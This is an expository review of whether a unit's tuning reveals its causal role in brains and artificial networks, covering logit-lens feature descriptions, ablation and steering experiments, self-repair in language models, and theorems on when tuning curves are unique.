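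The random connections had so little effect because their influences largely cancelled out. If a neuron raises or lowers the activity of each of 10,000 others by 1 at random, their average activity typically changes by only about 0.01. So a neuron can have many strong outgoing connections but little influence on a particular variable. To interpret a projective field, a researcher needs to know both how many neurons receive the connections and how their activities combine.

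These simulations show that neurons can be tuned without contributing, but not that such neurons are common, because Dinc and colleagues had to add them by hand. In networks that they trained only to remember three bits, the tuning, contribution and input weights were strongly correlated across neurons (between 0.87 and 0.97), and few if any neurons were tuned without contributing. But a brain has more than one task, and the researchers suggest that one region might use such neurons to pass the results of its computation to another. These neurons would have no role in the computation they are tuned to but could have an important one elsewhere.

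### Units that matter without being tuned

The opposite can also happen. Suppose unit A carries a signal s plus noise z, and unit B carries only the noise:

A = s + z, B = z

Suppose unit A carries a signal s plus noise, and unit B carries only the same noise. A later stage can recover s exactly by subtracting B from A. B has a flat tuning curve for s because the noise is unrelated to s, but the subtraction doesn't work without B. If the noise has four times the variance of s, A alone explains only 20% of the variance in s, while A and B together explain all of it.

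B is still useful if it measures the noise imperfectly. Suppose the signal has a variance of 1, z has a variance of 4, and B also contains independent noise with a variance of 1. The best correction is to subtract 0.8B from A. The remaining noise is 0.2z minus 0.8 times B's own noise, and its variance is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. The correction therefore removes 80% of the original noise variance.

Something like this might happen in the visual cortex, where movement affects the activity of many neurons. If one neuron responded to both orientation and movement and another only to movement, a later stage could use the second to correct the first. An experimenter who first discarded every neuron without orientation tuning would lose the second one and could underestimate the usable information in the remaining neurons.

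Haufe and colleagues made a related point about decoders in 2014. A decoder for s would give B a large negative weight. B's activity is unrelated to s, so this weight doesn't mean that B's activity falls when s rises. A decoder's weights show how the decoder combines the units, but not what each unit is tuned to or whether the brain combines them in the same way.

### The input and output sides of language-model features

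Projective fields are easier to interpret in a language model, because its final layer has a known meaning. A matrix called the unembedding turns the activity there into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. Researchers can apply the same matrix to the direction d_i of a sparse autoencoder feature to list the tokens that the feature would directly promote. This method, known as the logit lens, requires only the model's weights and the feature's direction, so researchers don't need to run the model on any text.

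Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, used this list to describe what features do, and compared the results with ordinary descriptions based on the passages that most activate a feature. In a third method, they amplified the feature on 32 random passages and recorded which tokens' logits changed most on average. In each case, a language model turned the evidence into a short description. They applied the methods to thousands of neurons and sparse autoencoder features from four language models.

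In the input test of each description, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. The output test used three sets of text, one generated while amplifying the feature and the other two while amplifying two other features chosen at random. A language model had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

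Descriptions based on activating passages usually did better on the input test, and those based on effects did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. For neurons in one version of Llama 3.1, for example, 86% of the ordinary descriptions passed the input test, compared with 71% of those based on the logit lens. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. Even then, descriptions failed the output test for about a third of features in the main stream of activity between layers and about half of features in other parts of the network. Some of these failures may be due to the test itself, which the researchers describe as fairly noisy.

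One feature was mostly active on text about competition in business and finance, and it promoted words related to war. One might label it "business competition" from the activating passages alone, or "war" from the promoted words alone. Together, the passages and words suggest that the feature helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input description. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relationship. Agreement may be lower among features in general, because the researchers considered only descriptions that had passed both tests.

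A unit's outgoing connections can help even when there is no tuning to describe. In some of the autoencoders that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied, up to 29% of the features were "dead", meaning that no passage in the researchers' collection activated them. The researchers used the tokens that dead features promoted or suppressed to write new inputs. These activated 62% of the dead features they tested in the main stream of activity, but only 9% of those in another part of the network. Many of the features had therefore seemed dead only because the collection lacked text that would activate them.

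### Scoring the two sides separately

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature one score for its input side and another for its output side. Both scores start from the 20 tokens at the top of the feature's logit-lens list. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, the researchers gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the feature. They took the highest-ranked token from the list and calculated

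P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. A token's rank has little effect unless the token ranks very low, and then its probability is tiny anyway, so the score is close to the increase in probability.

Arad and colleagues measured both scores for 100 features in every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between usually scored low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

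| Feature | Top token on its list | Input score | Output score | Effect of amplifying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, no. 9508 | "primary" | 0.82 | 0.000005 | Little effect at first, then repetition of "school" |
| Layer 22, no. 8827 | "hair" | 0 | 0.81 | Fluent text that mentions hair |
| Layer 18, no. 6820 | "contact" | 0.87 | 0.22 | Repetition of "lenses" |

The first feature seems to pass on to later layers the information that the current word is "primary". When researchers amplify it, the model continues as if the last word were "primary", and "school" is a likely continuation. The "contact" feature has a similar effect, even though its output score is fairly high. These features make the model write text that is related to, but not the same as, what they are tuned to.

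The scores are useful for choosing features for steering, which means raising or lowering a unit's activity to change the output. Arad and colleagues report that removing features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, but that comparison is with another group's published results. In their own experiments, the average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer, a factor of 1.9, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another, a factor of only 1.2. Asking the model for the desired content scored about 1.07 at both layers. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several steering methods and tasks, that choosing features only by how well their activity correlated with a behaviour was not the best way to produce that behaviour.

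A well-tuned feature can have a low input score. For example, a feature that was active on every French word and promoted the English translations would have clear tuning, but its input score would be zero because the two sets of tokens differ. Likewise, a feature with a low output score may have a large effect on later layers without raising the probability of the tokens on its list. So the rarity of features with two high scores shows only that few features both respond to and promote the same tokens. Well-tuned features may still often affect the output.

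Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, avoid part of this problem by examining an autoencoder's encoder and decoder weights separately. The encoder weights determine when a feature becomes active, and the decoder weights determine what it adds to the model's activity. Liu and Deng compared the encoder weights with the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and the decoder weights with those that represent tokens at its output. They then counted the features whose best-matching tokens formed a coherent group.

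In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features with a coherent group on the input side was very high in the first layers and close to zero after the first third of the model. On the output side, the share started near zero and rose to more than half in the final layer. In two Gemma 2 models, both shares were high at the beginning and end and lower in the middle. Gemma uses the same token vectors at its input and output, so the two measurements are hard to separate. The shared vectors also affect the input score of Arad and colleagues, who tested only Gemma models and used the output side to define a feature's tokens. In the early layers of Llama, their input score would probably be low even for a feature that recognised a single word.

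Liu and Deng found that some features mainly affect attention, the mechanism that lets a language model use information from earlier tokens. These features change which earlier tokens a position attends to, or how much later positions attend to it. To check this, they removed features that appeared important for attention based on the weights and, for comparison, other features of similar strength active at the same position. Removing the important features typically changed attention at least 43 times as much for those that affect what a position attends to, and at least 9 times as much for those that affect how much attention it receives. A list of the tokens a feature promotes could miss this role entirely. However, the method examines only the next layer, so it can't trace effects through several layers.

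### Effects that depend on the context

The weights of a projective field are fixed in a trained language model, but their effect on the output can change between inputs. In the three-unit network, the output was a weighted sum, so adding 1 to unit 1's activity always raised the output by 0.5. In a language model, later layers can amplify, redirect or cancel a feature's contribution, depending on the other activity in the model.

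Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this by removing the same feature in many different contexts. For feature j in context c, they calculated

Δ_j(c) = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

This gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. If a feature always promoted the same tokens, its lists of numbers from different contexts would be nearly proportional to one another. Hoang and colleagues found few features like this in any of the three types of autoencoder they tested, all from one layer of a small Gemma 2 model.

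They expected the results to depend on a feature's role. "Value-like" features are associated with particular facts, such as the country a city is in, while "pointer-like" features are associated with an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one task, the prompt included a sequence of random words followed by "enlarged", and later repeated the sequence. The model had to find the first occurrence and copy the word after it. A pointer-like feature that helped with this would promote "enlarged" in that prompt and a different word in another.

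The effects of pointer-like features were mostly scattered, and no small set of directions described them well. The effects of value-like features more often had a simple structure, though it usually involved several directions instead of one. The comparison has some weaknesses, because the copying task yielded only four or five pointer-like features per autoencoder while the task about cities yielded thousands of value-like ones, and the researchers used different methods to select the two groups.

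When a feature's effect depends on context, its average effect on the output can also hide its role, just as an average over inputs can. Suppose a copying feature raises the logit of the correct word by 3 in each of 32 prompts, and the correct word is different every time. Averaged over the prompts, no word's logit rises by more than about 0.1, so the feature appears to do almost nothing even though it helps with every answer.

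## Removing or changing a unit to test its role

If an experimenter can't tell what a unit does from its connections, they can change its activity and see what happens to the output. This is the most direct way to find out whether a network uses a unit. Researchers have also used it to test whether sharply tuned units matter more than others, and they have reached different answers, partly because they measured different things.

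### Ways to intervene

The simplest ablation sets a unit's activity to zero, but zero may be an unusual value for that unit. Suppose a unit's activity is 9 for houses and 11 for faces. Setting it to zero removes the difference that distinguishes houses from faces, but it also removes a steady input of about 10 that later units may need to work. Fixing the activity at 10 removes the difference and keeps the steady input.

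| Intervention | What the experimenter does | What a change in the output suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Sets the activity to zero | The network needs the unit's information or its steady input |
| Mean ablation | Fixes the activity at its average | The network needs the activity to vary |
| Resample ablation | Swaps in the unit's activity from an unrelated input | The network needs the activity to fit the current input |
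| Steering | Raises or lowers the activity | The unit can push the output in some direction |
| Restoration | Takes the activity from a run with a clean input and puts it into a run with a damaged one | The unit carries something that the damage removed |
| Hold | Keeps the unit at its old value while other units change | The other units act partly through this one |

Neuroscientists use cruder versions of these methods. They destroy tissue, silence it with drugs or light, or stimulate it with electrical current, and they usually affect many neurons at once.

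The result means little without comparison units. A network that loses 20 face-selective units might get worse at recognising faces simply because it has lost 20 units. The experimenter should therefore also remove other sets of 20 from the same layer, with similar levels of activity, and compare the damage. It is just as important to test an ability that shouldn't change, such as recognising cars. If the network gets equally bad at that, the units weren't specific to faces. For steering, the comparison is an equally large push in a different direction.

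### The dispute over selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the most selective units in image classifiers are the most important. They measured each unit's selectivity for classes, such as "dog" or "ship", with the index

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activity for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean activity for all the others. They then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network performed on new images.

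In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was only 0.095. In a larger network that classified small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. The results were similar with mutual information, which also counts small amounts of information about many classes. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or searching for the inputs that best activate them, could give a misleading picture of a network.

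They also found that fixing units at their average did more damage than setting them to zero, the opposite of what one would expect from the unit with activities of 9 and 11. These networks turn any negative activity into zero, so zero was probably an ordinary value for many of the units.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected that overall accuracy can hide large losses in individual classes. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, and small gains in other classes can offset that. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered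 accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

Looking for the worst-hit class creates a selection problem, like choosing the highest point of a noisy tuning curve. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images per class. Suppose that removing a unit changes whether the network is right on 4% of the images in every class, and that on average it fixes as many errors as it causes. The unit isn't specific to any class, yet the worst-hit of the 365 classes will lose about 4 points by chance. Losses of 23 or 50 points are far too large to arise this way. Zhou and colleagues also had a good control for the layer as a whole. They removed random directions in the layer's activity instead of units and again looked for the worst-hit class. Removing units did more damage to single classes.

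In this analysis, removing more selective units did tend to hurt performance more on the worst-hit class. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, answered that the relationship was weak, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant for every class. The two groups' results are compatible, because some selective units have specific roles but a high selectivity index is a poor way to identify them.

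Ablating single units can also mislead because several units may do the same job, so that removing any one of them has little effect. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study that removed many units together, and its results suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial after all. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place, because it damages a network that already relies on the units it has.

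Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In one image network, a moderate penalty reduced mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as in the ordinary network. In a second network, the researchers cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lost only 2 percentage points of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered the first network's accuracy even at the smallest α they tried, and lowered it to about 25% at the largest.

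The penalised networks might still have been selective, with their selectivity spread over combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combination with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell, but it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so the networks may have kept class-selective combinations close to the output. The penalty did not apply to the output layer, because a classifier's output has to be selective for classes.

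These experiments are good evidence that an image network can do without highly class-selective units. They are weaker evidence about the role of selective units in an ordinary network, since the penalty produces a different network that may solve the task differently. The index also measures selectivity only for whole classes. A unit that responds to wheels on cars, lorries and bicycles would score low, even though its tuning is clear and could be useful.

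### Units that add and remove objects

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) looked for units like the wheel detector by comparing the regions of an image where a unit was most active with the outlines of objects, parts, materials and colours. They labelled the unit with whichever matched best.

Their first network, which also classified places, had 512 units in its last convolutional layer. They ranked these units by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other places. The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without these four, accuracy on that two-way choice fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, and without the top 20 it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed (53.3% to 52.6%). When they kept only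 the top 20 units, the network still identified ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy. The result isn't circular, because they ranked the units on one set of images and measured the effect of removing them on another.

This shows that the important units had sensible tuning, but not that units with sensible tuning are important. In a second experiment, Bau and colleagues chose units by their tuning. They used a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures, in this case of churches and their surroundings. They switched off the 20 units whose activity best matched the trees in its pictures. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in the parts that the trees had covered.

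The researchers also switched on 20 "door" units at chosen spots in the image. On a building, a door usually appeared, in a size and style that fitted the building. In the sky or on a tree, the same activity produced almost nothing. The units therefore help to draw doors, but later layers determine whether one appears at a given spot. Such units were also not the only source of an object. Nearly half of the tree area survived the ablation, and in a generator of kitchens, windows could appear while a unit that usually accompanied them was inactive.

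*GAN Dissection* (2018) found that some objects are harder to remove from generated images than others. In pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, but doing the same for tables and chairs only made them smaller. The researchers suggest that the generator had learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference room. If so, a small effect could mean that many parts of the network help produce the object.

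### Tuned units that could be left out

In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) used the pictures neuroscientists use to locate face, body and scene areas in the human brain to find units with the same preferences in 35 trained networks. They then tried to predict activity in those brain areas from the networks' activity. Leaving out the category-selective units made little difference to the predictions, while using only those units made the predictions much worse. The researchers concluded that the units were neither necessary nor sufficient.

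That conclusion is about predicting brain scans. Like Luo and colleagues' exclusion test on place units, it shows that other units carry similar information, but not whether the network itself uses the selective units to recognise anything. Studies that tested recognition have found that it does. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, removed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, and each removal caused its own pattern of recognition problems. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) also describes steering, in which pushing 15% of a model's face-selective units towards "face" made the model report a face for nearly every picture. This shows that the units can cause the report, though perhaps only at levels of activity that ordinary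 pictures rarely produce.

Radar images provide a clear recent case of units that are precisely tuned but don't play the role their tuning suggests. Radar images of the ground contain speckle, a grainy pattern that arises when echoes from many small objects interfere with one another. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, studied a model that receives about a quarter of a radar image and reconstructs the rest. They found 38 neurons that responded selectively to speckle.

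The researchers first worked out what these neurons respond to. Speckle has an unusual distribution of pixel values, with a long tail of dark ones, and a typical spatial arrangement. The researchers made one set of images that kept the values but arranged them like a different texture, and others that kept the average and spread but changed the tail. With fine-grained speckle, 37 of the 38 neurons responded more strongly to both real speckle and the rearranged version than to the images with a different tail, so they were responding mostly to the distribution of values. With coarser grain, the arrangement mattered more.

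Next came restoration. The researchers ran the model on a clean scene and on the same scene with speckle, then copied the clean activity of chosen neurons into the speckled run. They scored each reconstruction by its correlation r with the true scene and calculated

recovery = (r_restored − r_speckled) / (r_clean − r_speckled)

Correcting the 36 neurons that remained selective when most of the image was hidden made the reconstruction slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5%. Correcting a different set of 64 neurons in the model's first block recovered 44.1%, while random sets of 64 neurons from the same layer recovered between 0.2% and 5.1%. Singh and Krishna had chosen the different set by multiplying the change that speckle caused in each neuron's activity by the estimated effect of that change on the score. They chose the neurons on one set of scenes and tested them on another.

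Comparing the 36 selective neurons with the 64 useful ones isn't quite fair, especially since most of the selective ones are in later blocks. A follow-up compared equal numbers from those blocks, and selective neurons still did worse, at −3.1% against 18.8%. The researchers also restored the 64 useful neurons while holding the 36 selective ones at their speckled values, and 96.5% of the improvement remained, so the selective neurons evidently don't have to change for the reconstruction to improve.

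These neurons could still have another role. A hold keeps a neuron's contribution in place, so it can't show that the contribution is useless. The neurons may help the model adjust to a noisy image, in which case giving them clean values would wrongly indicate that the image was clean. Singh and Krishna didn't test this. The 64 neurons they found useful were useful for a particular task, and restoring them gave no clear benefit when the model was used to classify land cover.

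### How interventions mislead

A network can respond to an ablation in a way that hides what the unit was doing. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied this in attention heads, the separate parts that make up a layer's attention mechanism. A head's direct effect is how much its output raises the logit of the correct next token. If nothing else changed, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 would lower that logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3, which is the amount of self-repair.

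Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several language models, using a million tokens of text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original effect, so the model did better without a head that had been supporting the right answer.

Part of the repair requires no backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides its activity by a number S that grows with the overall size of that activity. Removing a head often makes the activity smaller, so the new number, S′, is smaller too, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer of a model whose parts work in parallel, the change in the logit is

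change = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% difference in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components wrote, but erase less when a head's output is missing.

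The size of this problem depends on the type of ablation. For one head, on the tokens where it mattered most, the rescaling pushed toward repair 91% of the time with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. An experimenter who sees only a small drop can compare it with the head's direct effect, or hold later components at their original values, before concluding that the head did nothing.

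Silencing a brain region can lead to the opposite error, making the region seem more important than it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on zebra finches by Otchy and colleagues (2015). Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song at once, but birds that had permanently lost the region recovered after a temporary deficit. The results differed because sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's output.

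A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a neuron that helps produce the song has the activity

r = max(0, song signal + steady input − threshold)

The song signal varies between 0 and 4. The steady input from the other region and the threshold are both 5, so they cancel and the neuron's activity equals the song signal. When the experimenter silences the region, the steady input disappears and the neuron stops firing, even though the region never carried information about the song. If the threshold then drifts down to zero over the following days, the neuron's activity equals the song signal again and the song returns. Recovery after a permanent loss is also ambiguous, because another region could have taken over the lost region's job.

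Interventions can also push a network into states that it never normally enters. For example, a unit's activity might range from 0 to 10, and it might connect to a later unit that responds only to inputs above 20. Steering the first unit to 30 will switch on the second and may greatly change the output, but no ordinary input would have this effect. Morcos and colleagues similarly warned that ablating a unit by fixing it at a very unlikely value would probably damage performance drastically. Experimenters can reduce this risk by setting the unit to values that real inputs produce and checking how the effect grows with the size of the change.

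Replacing only part of a layer's activity can mislead even when the new values are ordinary. Makelov and colleagues (2023) described an illusion that can arise when researchers replace the activity along a single direction. In a simple example with two units, unit a is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing downstream uses it. Unit b can change the output, but it is always 0 in normal operation. The experimenter takes an input without the feature, where (a, b) = (−1, 0), and replaces its activity along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the value from an input that has the feature, where (a, b) = (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). Unit b is now active and the output changes, so the diagonal direction seems to carry the feature to the output.

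In this example, replacing a alone, b alone or both units completely would have no effect, which exposes the mistake. An effect that appears for one direction but vanishes when the experimenter replaces all the units involved completely is therefore a warning sign. In a reply, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of the illusion is too broad, because some reasonable explanations would also meet it, and that the cases found in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The two-unit example is sound even if Wu and colleagues are right, because the disagreement is over how to recognise the problem in a trained model and how often it occurs.

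### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a machine whose workings are fully known. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors, as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated these three video games as the chip's "behaviours".

The tuning analysis counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike and plotted the transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. Some transistors had strong tuning curves for brightness, but none of them has the function of representing it. They switch on and off as the chip carries out instructions, and a pixel's brightness depends on those instructions in a complicated, indirect way.

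They then disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference, and a similar number were necessary for all three games. The rest affected only one or two. An experimenter who knew nothing about computers might call a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor", and the lesion experiment would seem to confirm it.

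Transistors form circuits for simple operations, such as adding binary digits. Suppose that a transistor helps with one kind of subtraction and that, of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong uses this subtraction as it starts. Disabling the transistor will then stop only Donkey Kong. If the experiment included a hundred programs, the same lesion might stop forty, including some that aren't games. The transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong, but it is a mistake to name its role after the one behaviour in the experiment that depended on it.

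Other common analyses had similar results. For instance, Jonas and Kording averaged activity over regions of the chip and looked for statistical influences between regions. They found structure that would have been publishable if it had come from a brain, but it did not reveal how the chip works. However, a microprocessor is a harsh test because, unlike a brain, it was built by engineers to follow instructions exactly, and it has little of the redundancy that can protect a brain or a trained network from the loss of one unit.

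*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes applying a neuroscience method to a trained artificial network, using the result to form a hypothesis about how the network works, and then running experiments to test that hypothesis. This is a fairer test of the method than applying it to a chip, because artificial networks have more in common with brains. Their units combine many weighted inputs, and the networks learn their tasks from examples. Researchers can also record every unit and make any change they like.

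Lindsay regards it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how such a network solves its task, because researchers who already know the answer may credit a method with finding it when their own knowledge guided them. Without a known answer, they have to judge the method by follow-up experiments. Many of these would be ablations and steering, so researchers would need to control for self-repair and unusual activity there as well.

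### Relevance and role

The subtraction transistor is causally relevant to Donkey Kong, but its causal role is to help subtract. Hu and colleagues make this distinction in general terms. If intervening on a unit changes the output, the unit is causally relevant. To establish its role, researchers have to say what operation it performs, work out what else would follow if they were right, and choose an experiment whose result would differ under rival accounts. They should also predict what will stay the same.

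In the speckle study, restoring the 64 useful neurons might have helped because they carry information about the scene, or because any large change to their activity improves the reconstruction. Singh and Krishna also tried clean activity from a different scene, which should help only if the second explanation is right, and made the two changes equally large. Activity from the right scene recovered 44.4% of the loss, while activity from the wrong scene recovered −20.2%, meaning it made the reconstruction worse. They wrote down their designs before each measurement but did not register them publicly.

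Hu and colleagues take their own example from an experiment on planning in mice. A mouse had to wait for a short delay before making a movement, and during the delay, neurons in an area at the front of its motor cortex predicted which movement it would make. The area exists in both halves of the brain. To find out how the two sides keep the plan, the experimenters briefly silenced one side or both and watched what happened to the activity afterwards. Four possible arrangements make these predictions:

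| How the brain might keep the plan | After silencing one side | After silencing both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Each side keeps its own copy, with no exchange | The silenced side does not recover | Neither side recovers |
| Each side needs the other at every moment | Both sides lose the plan | Neither side recovers |
| Each side can keep the plan and restore the other | The silenced side recovers | Neither side recovers |
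| A different area keeps the plan and sends it to both | The silenced side recovers | Both sides recover |

The silenced side recovered quickly when the other was intact, but when the experimenters silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Only the third arrangement predicts both results. Silencing just one side could not have distinguished the third arrangement from the fourth, because both predict the same result. An experimenter who silenced one side and looked only at the movement might have seen little change and concluded that this side had nothing to do with the plan.

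## When tuning does reveal the role

Interventions are slow, and in a brain they are crude, so it would help to know when researchers can trust a tuning curve without them. In some networks, a tuning curve alone is never enough, because the network could do exactly the same job with different tuning curves. But this mathematical argument leaves out constraints on the units in brains and in most artificial networks.

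### How one function can have many tunings

Let Z stand for the activities of the units in a layer and W for their output weights, so that the output is WZ. Now replace Z with RZ, where R is a rotation that mixes the units' activities together. If the output weights change to WR⁻¹, which undoes the rotation, the output stays the same for every input:

(WR⁻¹)(RZ) = WZ

Consider two units that respond to the direction θ of a moving object, with z₁ = cos θ and z₂ = sin θ. Their preferred directions are 0° and 90°. The network has to report the horizontal part of the movement, cos θ, so the output weights are 1 and 0. Rotating the activities by 45° gives

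z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 = cos(θ − 45°)

z₂′ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2 = cos(θ − 135°)

The preferred directions are now 45° and 135°. With output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2, the output is still cos θ. In the original network only unit 1 contributes to the output, but in the rotated one both units contribute equally.

The rotation also preserves the similarity between the layer's responses to any two inputs, so many comparisons of whole populations would not detect it. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington note in *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) that such concerns have led neuroscientists to debate whether single neurons are the right thing to study.

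### What limits the freedom to rotate

Many artificial units output zero whenever their input is negative. If two such units receive inputs of 1 and −1, they output 1 and 0. If a 45° rotation mixes the inputs first, they become 0 and −1.41, both outputs are 0, and no choice of output weights can recover the signal. A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately therefore makes the units different from other directions in the layer's activity. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, note that theories of specialised neurons often give a central role to such nonlinearities and to limits on connectivity.

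The main stream of activity between a language model's layers has no nonlinearity of this kind, so we have less reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful. The BERT "neurons" that seemed to have a different meaning in each collection of sentences were coordinates of this stream. This may be why random directions produced equally clear patterns.

Firing rates can't be negative, which also limits rotation. A neuron could avoid negative values by adding a constant baseline to its firing, but the extra spikes use energy. Suppose two units encode two variables, x and y, that each range from −1 to 1. Each unit adds the smallest baseline that keeps its activity nonnegative, and energy use is the mean squared activity summed over both units. The table compares units that each follow one variable with units that follow the 45° mixtures (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2.

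| Combinations of x and y that occur | Cost with one variable per unit | Cost with mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination, equally often (a square) | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| Only x = cos θ and y = sin θ (a circle) | 3 | 3 |
| Never extreme values of both at once (a diamond) | 2.33 | 1.33 |

With the square, the mixtures reach −1.41 and need a larger baseline, so the units need less activity if each follows one variable. With the circle, every rotation needs the same activity, so nothing determines the preferred directions. With the diamond, the mixtures have a smaller range than x and y, so units that respond to both variables need the least activity.

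Dorrell and colleagues prove an exact version of this result for networks that must reproduce their input through non-negative linear units while keeping activity and weights small. Each unit in the best network follows at most one underlying variable if and only if the range of combinations of the variables is rectangular enough. How rectangular it must be depends on how the input mixes the variables. Mixed tuning can therefore be the best solution to a task.

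An energy cost also discourages tuned units that have no effect. Training should push these units towards silence unless another task needs them.

Even when efficiency determines the tuning, the peak of a curve can suggest the wrong role. Some cells in the retina, called ON cells, fire more as a stimulus gets stronger, and OFF cells fire more as it gets weaker. An OFF cell might look like a detector of darkness, but it can be half of a pair that conveys one variable, with each cell covering part of the range. Dorrell and colleagues show that, in their model, the ON channel alone is more efficient when

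P(I = 0) > ⟨I⟩² / ⟨I²⟩

where I is the strength of the stimulus and the angle brackets mean averages. If the stimulus is sometimes absent and otherwise takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often, the OFF channel disappears once the stimulus is absent more than 43% of the time. So the tuning depends on how common each stimulus is, even though the task stays the same.

### When every optimal network has the same tuning

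The same paper contains a theorem about when a network's tuning curves are unique. If two networks' responses have the same pattern of similarities, they can differ only by a rotation or reflection. When a non-negative network has the best possible pattern and its tuning curves are different enough from one another, every such change except reordering the units makes some activity negative. All non-negative networks with the best pattern then contain the same tuning curves.

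"Different enough" can be defined on a graph with one axis for each unit and one point for each input. The smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points must contain an ellipse that is centred on the average activity and just reaches zero for each unit. A further technical condition limits where the shape and the ellipse may touch. Many ellipses could qualify, but only one has to satisfy the conditions.

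A simpler case is a population in which every unit is sometimes the only one active. Suppose two place cells have separate fields on a track, with rates of (10, 0) at one place and (0, 10) at another. Rotating these points in either direction makes one of the rates negative. Only swapping the cells is allowed. But if the fields overlap so much that each cell always fires at least half as fast as the other, all the points lie at least 26° from either axis, and rotating them by up to 26° in either direction produces new tuning curves without negative rates. Dorrell and colleagues show the same contrast with simulated place cells.

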